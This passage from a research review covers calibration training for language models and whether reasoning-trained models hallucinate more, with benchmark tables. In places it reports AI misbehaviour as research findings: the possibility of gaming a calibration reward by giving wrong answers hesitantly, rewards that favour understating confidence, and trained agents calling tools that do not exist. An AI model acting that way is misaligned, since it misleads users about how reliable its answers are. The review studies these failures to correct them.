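3. A second copy of Mistral-7B, the listener, accepts or rejects the response.
4. DPO trains the speaker on about 14,000 pairs, ranked by whether the answer was right and whether the listener accepted it.

Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that the listener rejects tie for the highest rank. Right answers that the listener rejects rank next, and wrong answers that the listener accepts rank lowest. Two Llama models were also trained on the same pairs. In the table, confidence means the listener's probability of accepting a response.

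| Speaker | AUROC: before | AUROC: after | ECE: before | ECE: after | Abstained: before (%) | Abstained: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 13.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 32.8 |

Pairs ranked by correctness alone raised AUROC only to 0.58, 0.63 and 0.65, so the listener made a large difference. The models also learned to abstain, although none of the training responses abstained.

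Five people then judged Mistral-7B's answers to 100 questions, skipping any they could answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, but about as many right answers (31 and 30). The test was small, but it shows that the benefit does not depend on a simulated listener. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%. The trained model could also be rude when it was sure, and gave "Duh" as its explanation for one answer about Pearl Harbor.

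LACIE ranks a wrong answer expressed with suitable doubt as high as a right one, so a model could in principle satisfy its objective by giving bad answers hesitantly. This apparently did not happen, since accuracy on the questions the model attempted stayed about the same. LACIE's success with DPO also suggests that preference training causes overconfidence mainly through which answers are labeled as preferred in the training pairs.

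### Good calibration, useless confidence

Model B in the earlier four-model comparison had a perfect ECE, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Training with a Brier score can produce the same result. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and its stated confidence changes in two stages.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
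| 95% for every answer | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

After the first change, the model is like B, and a user who accepts only answers given with at least 80% confidence gets none. After the second change, the same user gets 50 answers, 45 of them right.

The Brier score improves by 0.12 when the model lowers its confidence in every answer to its average accuracy, and by another 0.09 when it learns which answers are more likely to be wrong. A model can therefore get more than half of the improvement without learning anything about individual answers. Its confidence will then be too high on a harder test, where its average accuracy is lower.

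### Low confidence rarely appears in training

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) attributed persistent overconfidence to the confidence a model states before calibration training begins. They sampled ten responses to each training problem from three models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. On-policy training therefore gets few chances to reinforce low stated confidence.

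Their theory treats the choice of a confidence value as a choice among actions. Each value has a logit, a score that determines its probability, and training changes the logits in proportion to the gradient. For value i, the gradient is:

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model states value i, uᵢ is that value's expected reward (the negative Brier score), and J is the average reward over all values. If one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute values of the gradients sum to at most 2ε.

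Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time but states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 responses and 30% in the other two. Stating 30% has a higher expected reward (−0.21, compared with −0.63 for stating 95%), but the model does it so rarely that the gradient toward 30% is only about 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.008. All the gradients together come to 0.017, below the limit of 0.04. If the model stated each number half the time, the gradient toward 30% would be 0.106, about 13 times as large.

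By this result, learning should start slowly but not stall permanently, because the gradient grows as the model states low confidence more often. The formula also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and that division can give a single low-confidence response a large advantage within its group. But a confidence value with a 2% probability appears in only about 15% of groups of eight responses.

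The evidence that overconfidence persists comes from measurements. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, whose reward combines correctness with a Brier score, and the model still used only a few confidence values. Of two math tests, MinervaMath and MATH-500, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is CalibSFT, an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each problem and replace the confidence in each response with the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, a right answer gets a confidence of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0.1. Across all the responses, these targets average 0.2, which matches the success rate.

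Wang and colleagues drew equal numbers of responses for each target value because 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all of these responses, but reasoning and answers only from the correct ones. CalibSFT follows the same logic as Schulman's advice to teach "I don't know" by imitation first.

The results are averages over eight math tests and eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge, which were not part of the training.

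| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math: accuracy (%) | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | Other: accuracy (%) | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLVR | 64.2 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 43.9 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

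Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not improve during their RLCR run, but RLCR has a clearly higher AUROC than the untrained model in these final tests. The weakness they describe is real but less severe than it appears from that training curve.

CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. Used alone, it nearly halved ECE on subjects outside mathematics while AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became less overconfident but worse at identifying its errors. Applied before RLCR, it lowered ECE on those subjects by 0.13 and raised AUROC by only 0.02. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT therefore mostly corrected the overall level of confidence.

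### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (March 2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues argue instead that one reward cannot train accuracy and calibration together without interference. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a right-or-wrong reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. RLCR corrected much of this, reducing ECE from 0.52 to 0.22 on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, but accuracy also fell from 40.0% to 32.8%.

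Their proof concerns an overconfident model whose more confident responses are also more likely to be correct. Training for accuracy shifts probability toward correct responses, which raises average confidence. Training against overconfidence shifts probability away from confident responses, which are more often correct. The two gradients therefore partly oppose each other.

However, the derivation treats the model's accuracy as fixed, and improving accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong, for an average of 84%. If its accuracy rises to 50%, its average confidence rises only to 85%, and the gap shrinks from 44 points to 35. A model can also learn to state lower confidence in the same answer, which corrects its confidence without affecting accuracy.

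RLCR's formula suggests a simpler kind of interference. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. A model that has learned to doubt its answers to hard problems may therefore earn little more for solving one than for failing. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this effect only if every response in a group states the same confidence.

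Ma and colleagues call their remedy Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The reasoning and answer receive a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The stated confidence receives a separate reward, equal to the negative of its distance from a target. That target combines the accuracy of the whole group of responses with the correctness of the single response. The first reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the second affects only the confidence tokens.

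The distance penalty isn't proper for this mixed target either. If 60% of a group's answers are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are right minimizes its average penalty by always stating a confidence of 0.8, although its chance of being right is 0.6.

Two later teams trained the same model on the same math problems with both methods: Wang and colleagues, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. The teams used different test sets, so results are comparable only within a row.

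| Team | RLVR: accuracy (%) | RLCR: accuracy (%) | DCPO: accuracy (%) | RLVR: ECE | RLCR: ECE | DCPO: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

RLCR was less accurate than RLVR in two experiments and more accurate in the third, with average differences all below three points. AIME24, where RLCR lost seven points, has only 30 problems, and RLCR scored higher than RLVR on three of the other four tests in that experiment. If the gradients necessarily put accuracy and calibration in conflict, the loss in accuracy should be more consistent. DCPO was at least as accurate as RLVR every time, but it was not always better calibrated than RLCR.

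Ma and colleagues also removed parts of DCPO one at a time. With a single combined signal for answer and confidence, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26. Without on-policy training, accuracy was 56.3% and ECE was 0.22. In their setup, separating the rewards and training on-policy each improved accuracy and calibration, though the exact cause is unclear.

### Is the written number the bottleneck?

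Fan and colleagues argue that better rewards cannot fix everything, because sampling a number as text creates two problems of its own.

Sampling a written confidence number adds noise. Suppose the right confidence for an answer is 70%, and the model writes 50% half the time and 90% the other half. Its average is correct, but each report is off by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to the squared error. A model can avoid this noise by always writing the same number after the same text, but in practice models reuse a few numbers for right and wrong answers alike. A sampled number also passes no gradient back to the model, so the training signal shows only that 90% earned a poor reward, not how far or in which direction to move.

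The second argument applies to reinforcement learning but not to written confidence in general, since the ConfTuner loss of Li and colleagues gives written confidence a direct gradient.

Fan and colleagues' alternative, CREDO (Confidence REaDOut), reserves one token for high confidence and one for low confidence. At a fixed place after the answer, it reads the probabilities of both tokens and divides the high-confidence token's probability by their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.06 for high and 0.02 for low give a confidence of 0.75. A squared-error loss trains this value toward the same kind of mixed target as in DCPO, while reinforcement learning trains the answer. When training the answer, CREDO also gives more weight to surprising outcomes, such as a wrong answer with high confidence.

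The next table shows each model's accuracy on its most confident math answers, and how many different cutoffs its confidence values allow.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Most confident 50%: right (%) | Most confident 80%: right (%) | Possible cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 92.7 | 91.5 | 21 |
| RLCR | 95.2 | 91.0 | 15 |
| DCPO | 95.8 | 94.1 | 22 |
| CREDO | 98.6 | 96.2 | 372 |

Some of CREDO's lead comes from solving more problems. In programming, it had 932 cutoffs compared with DCPO's 10, but its advantage over DCPO at 80% coverage was within the margin of error.

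To remove sampling noise from the confidence scores, Fan and colleagues took the older models, without retraining them, and calculated an average confidence from the probabilities of the digits they might write. In mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for RLVR, from 0.83 to 0.85 for RLCR and from 0.85 to 0.86 for DCPO. The RLVR model now ranked its answers about as well as the two models with calibration rewards, but its ECE fell only from 0.20 to 0.19. Sampling had hidden some of the model's ability to recognize its errors, but removing the noise did not correct its overconfidence.

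Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both observe that models repeat a few high confidence numbers before and after training. CalibSFT's gains show that a better starting point helps even when the model still writes its confidence as text. CREDO's comparisons do not include a model with that starting point, so they do not show how much a direct readout would add. The explanations are also compatible, since a model could begin with too few low numbers, lose information each time it samples a number, and get a muddled reward for the result.

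### Adding confidence in the reasoning

The most recent proposal keeps both the written number and the combined reward. In October 2026, Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, had the model state one confidence for its answer, cₐ, and another for its reasoning, cᵣ. They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

right answer: λ₁(cₐ − cᵣ)², wrong answer: λ₂cᵣ²

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. The model loses reward if its two confidences differ when the answer is right, or if it has high confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong.

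This penalty rewards a model slightly more for understating its confidence than for reporting it accurately. If both weights were 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most reward by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. This bias may help in practice, because overconfident models need to state lower confidence, but some of the improvement in ECE may come from a general drop in stated confidence.

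The results are consistent with this. Lee and Lee trained on math problems and tested on six other sets of reasoning and factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16 with RL-ARC, while AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely above chance. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. On the math tests, RLCR was less accurate than RLVR by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B. RL-ARC recovered most of the loss for Qwen2.5-7B but little of it for Qwen3-8B.

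All these methods compare confidence with whether the answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead mainly trains models to state confidence that matches their own uncertainty, estimated from how consistently they answer. If a model asked for a person's birthplace answers Leeds in nine samples out of ten and states 90% confidence, it is faithful in this sense even if the person was born in York. A model can therefore report its internal state accurately and still be overconfident, misleading people when it is consistently wrong.

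## Do models trained to reason hallucinate more?

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models largely with RLVR, whose usual right-or-wrong reward favors guessing over abstaining. In 2025, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models in some tests and less in others. The results differ partly because researchers calculate the "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by different totals.

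### What a hallucination rate divides by

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Abstained | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 40% | 53% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 29% | 91% |
| Right minus wrong | 10 | −5 |

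Model B is more accurate and also makes two and a half times as many errors. All three rates are higher for B, but the gap looks small if we divide errors by attempts and very large if we divide them by the questions each model did not answer correctly.

The rates can even rank two models in opposite orders. A model with 80 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 2 abstentions is wrong on 18% of all questions, slightly less than A, but on 90% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, about three times A's rate. This last rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer, but not how often it lacks the answer. It is used in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025).

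### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI (2025) drew attention to the problem in April 2025 with a report on safety tests, called a system card, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The results are percentages, and the "neither" columns show what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from 100.

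| Model | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: wrong | PersonQA: neither | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 20 | 79 | 1 |

The PersonQA rates probably cover all questions, with abstentions making up the remainder, although the card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the rates covered only attempted answers, right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, and they don't.

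If so, o3 attempted 29 more of every 100 PersonQA questions than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This is much like the difference between A and B. o3 scores higher than o1 if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the reward for a right one, and lower if the penalty is larger.

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more of both accurate and inaccurate claims. The company expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It also wrote that the cause needed more research.

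OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so these figures show a difference between two generations of reasoning models. They provide little evidence about whether reasoning itself causes more hallucination.

### The effect of the training pipeline

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reported a gain on SimpleQA for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, set out to explain why R1 improved while o3 seemed to get worse. They tested 12 released reasoning models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, and sorted the models by how their developers had trained them:

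- **SFT, then reinforcement learning:** the model first imitates long examples of reasoning, then practices on problems with checkable answers.
- **Reinforcement learning only:** the model skips the imitation stage.
- **Distillation only:** the model imitates reasoning that a stronger model wrote, with no reinforcement learning.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Without" means a related model that does not reason before answering, or the same model with its reasoning switched off.

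| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA: without | SimpleQA: with | TriviaQA: without | TriviaQA: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 6.7 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 | 9.0 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 | 1.8 | 45.4 | 15.5 |
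| RL only | DeepMath-Zero (7B) | 5.3 | 5.9 | 54.5 | 34.4 |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 5.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

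All four models trained with the full pipeline became more accurate on both tests. Every model in the other two groups became less accurate on at least one test and on average across the two. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline generally reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it.

The pattern is striking, but the groups differ in more than their stages of training. The full-pipeline models are mostly companies' flagship products, which probably received broader training than the research models in the second group. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its own base model. Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning while answering rather than the effect of training. They acknowledge that they trained no models themselves and that a stricter comparison would require doing so.

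Accuracy is also an indirect measure of hallucination, because a false answer, a refusal and an unfinished answer all lower it equally. This matters most for the models trained only with reinforcement learning. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated variations of one made-up line and never reached an answer. Yao and colleagues call this "flaw repetition" and found it in 18% of DeepMath-Zero's errors on SimpleQA, compared with 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. They also looked for final answers that contradict the reasoning before them. One distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz band in its reasoning, then named Fred Hager in its answer. Repetition and contradiction together account for at most 22% of DeepMath-Zero's errors on SimpleQA, so most of its errors have some other cause.

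On TriviaQA, calibration mostly followed the same pattern as accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE), computed using agreement among ten samples as the measure of confidence, fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B and rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero.

Yao and colleagues go further and claim that training with one stage erases the model's internal information about uncertainty. To test this, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer will be right. But nine of the ten probe accuracies in their table equal the same models' accuracy on TriviaQA to the last decimal. One is 15.5%, which the probe could raise to 84.5% by reversing every prediction. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, so it is not good evidence for the claim.

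### Errors inside the reasoning

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports lower scores for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model that Yao and colleagues also compared it with. R1 gave truthful answers to 45.2% of questions on TruthfulQA, compared with 53.0% for V3, and to 51.1% on HalluQA, a Chinese test, compared with 59.1% for V3. On HaluEval-QA, where a model picks the correct one of two answers, R1's accuracy was 51.8% and V3's was 70.6%. Across the two studies, R1 therefore did better than V3 on two tests of recall but worse on three tests built around tempting false answers.

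Li and Ng compared 12 models in six groups and reported that hallucination rose sharply after training with reinforcement learning or on long examples of reasoning. Only two of the six groups include a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B). The other four compare ordinary models with ones distilled from R1. In the same tests, however, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three measures, including TruthfulQA (62.4% to 59.0%). OpenAI's models were not in the six groups.

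The lowest scores may not reflect knowledge at all. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where random guessing would score 50%. Ignorance alone cannot explain a score so far below chance, so the model either strongly preferred false answers or often failed to give a usable one.

Li and Ng offer three theoretical reasons why a right-or-wrong reward might cause hallucination. The first is noise. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly, then a fraction 1 − p of its samples earn nothing and give no gradient. The ratio of noise to signal in a single sample is:

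√((1 − p) / p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is erratic. The second reason is that the model must try varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and many of those answers will be false. The third is that a model can get stuck if it always gives the same wrong answer, because every sample then earns 0 and nothing pushes it toward a different one.

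These arguments explain why errors on hard questions persist through training, but they are less able to explain why errors would become more common. A model stuck on a wrong answer must have acquired that answer somehow. The theory also leaves out abstention, which right-or-wrong rewards discourage.

They also read 200 HaluEval-QA responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right, and traced most of the errors to incorrect steps in the reasoning. A reward for the final answer does not penalize such steps if the answer is right. They therefore propose Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence from Wikipedia. A sentence earns 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

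FSPO then adjusts GRPO's advantages sentence by sentence. Suppose a response ends in a wrong answer and has an advantage of −0.8, and that one of its three sentences is supported, one is neutral and one is contradicted. The words in the supported sentence get +0.8 instead, while those in the other two keep −0.8. In a response with a positive advantage, the words in a contradicted sentence get a negative one. RLFH's claim-level rewards are similar, but they apply to the answer instead of the reasoning.

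Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 math problems. The table shows results before and after training, in percent.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

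The models became better at mathematics and more truthful in the same run, so reinforcement learning for reasoning does not have to increase hallucination. Any training on this mix would probably have produced some of the improvement. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO outperformed ordinary GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, which suggests the sentence checks helped. Its responses were about as long as GRPO's, so the model apparently did not pad its reasoning with easy facts. FSPO needs reference evidence for each factual question, which limits where developers can use it.

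### Lost refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied abstention directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on math problems with PPO and a right-or-wrong reward, then tested them on questions with no answer. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

All four models refused less often after training. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. But the models answered most of the unanswerable questions even before training.

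To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these. A refusal earned a reward of 1 on an altered problem and 0 on an ordinary one. Each pair of columns gives percentages for ordinary training and for the mixture.

| Model | UMWP refused: ordinary | UMWP refused: mixed | SelfAware refused: ordinary | SelfAware refused: mixed | GSM8K right: ordinary | GSM8K right: mixed |
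|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 | 90 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 | 80 | 80 |

The mixture worked well for the three larger models. The smallest model barely changed on UMWP, and it needed about 30% altered problems before it learned to refuse reliably.

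The reward also explains why a larger share of altered problems costs accuracy. Let v be the chance that a problem is flawed and p the chance of solving it if it is sound. Refusing earns v on average, while answering earns (1 − v)p, so refusing pays when:

p < v / (1 − v)

If 10% of problems are altered, a model that cannot tell flawed problems from sound ones should refuse whenever its chance of success is below 11%. The threshold rises to 43% when 30% are altered, and at 50% the model should refuse everything. The actual models could partly tell the difference, so they did not refuse everything. But at 50%, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from about 55% to 45%.

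Shi and colleagues argue that the trained models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, because the models also refused more often on SelfAware, a set of general questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. This result doesn't establish that, because a model could learn to recognize unanswerable questions without learning to recognize when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one. They also did not test the models on answerable factual questions, so a model that refused 99% of SelfAware questions might also refuse many ordinary questions about history or geography.

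### Invented tools

A reasoning model acting as an agent can also hallucinate by calling a tool that does not exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 specific tools, then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests is to admit that the request is impossible.

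Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to use tools, once with a reasoning step before each action and once without. Both runs used the same data and the same reward for completing tasks. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning version. The last column is the average reward on tasks where the right tools were available.

| Model | Hallucinated with no tool (%) | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool (%) | Task reward |
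|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, told to use only listed tools | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, then DPO on honest refusals | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

They conclude that the increase is associated with reasoning more than with reinforcement learning in general. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of reasoning itself, but the model with reasoning also learned the task far better. Its training may therefore have had a larger effect of every kind, including a stronger habit of calling tools. Always calling a tool would have worked well during training, because the model saw tasks that tools could solve.

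A general failure to follow instructions does not fully explain the invented calls, since the trained model scored only 2.6 points lower than before on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions. DPO reduced the invented calls but also erased almost half of the gain in task reward.

Two further experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond training with tools. Invented tool use also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the same model only on GSM8K's math problems. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts. On the no-tool test, the rate for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 74.3% with distillation and 34.8% without it.

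But reasoning does not always have a large effect. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its hallucination rate in the no-tool test from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more cases out of 296. The increase was larger when an irrelevant tool was present, from 36.2% to 56.8%. The prompt for reasoning models in that test told them to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged some of the calls. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B still honestly refused in about 95% of the no-tool cases, so a model can reason at length without inventing tools.

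Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. Training on mathematics barely changed the model's internal representations of math problems but shifted its representations of requests for tools much more. This fits with collateral damage, but it is only a correlation, and they do not present it as a complete causal account.

### Did the increase persist?

OpenAI's next generation of models reversed the trend. The GPT-5 system card calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the one that reasons before answering gpt-5-thinking. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists these percentage scores for the models without web access. The last column is again the remainder.

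| Model | Reasons first | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| o3 | Yes | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Yes | 11 | 31 | 58 |

The scores for o3 differ from those in OpenAI's April card, so the test conditions probably changed. In this table, both large reasoning models gave fewer wrong answers than the fast model of their generation. The model that started the debate, o3, gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o.

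The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* reports that in typical chats, the reasoning model o3 hallucinated slightly more often than GPT-4o (22% versus 20.6%). GPT-5, however, hallucinated less than half as often with reasoning as without it (4.8% versus 11.6%).

Web search accounts for some of this improvement. OpenAI reported that, with search enabled, GPT-5's responses when reasoning were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. According to HumanProgress, 0.8% of the claims in GPT-5's answers about people or places were false when it could browse, compared with 5.1% for o3. But when GPT-5 wrote literature reviews without web access, it got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o.

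OpenAI says on its launch page that it focused on making GPT-5 more reliable when reasoning about complex, open-ended questions, and that it added tests of open-ended factuality. It also says GPT-5 is more honest with users when a task is impossible, underspecified or missing a key tool. Yin and colleagues studied the failure to be honest in such cases. The page describes OpenAI's aims and how it measured progress, but not how it changed the reward.

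The share of incorrect claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning to 1.5% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2, according to AIgazine's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2. An AI model with web access graded the claims.

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test allows a comparison across developers. Its main score, the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

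Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table covers several leading models of 2026, all of which reason before answering. Artificial Analysis publishes the accuracy and the index, and subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. All columns except the index are percentages, and rounding may shift the calculated figures slightly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of those not right | Index |
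|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 62 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 | 43 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score about the same on this measure of knowledge, but GPT-5.5 gave 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions because it almost never abstained. Claude Fable 5.1 gave two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions than Fable 5, so its index stayed the same and its hallucination rate rose by ten points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the latest Artificial Analysis standings with an index of 44. Its accuracy is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 65%, so it answers at most about 21% of the questions wrong.

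MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that does not reason, has the lowest hallucination rate in those standings, at 1%. A model that small almost certainly achieves such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, and perhaps many it would get right. Reasoning models can have low rates too. Earlier in 2026, a reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of any model, at 17%.

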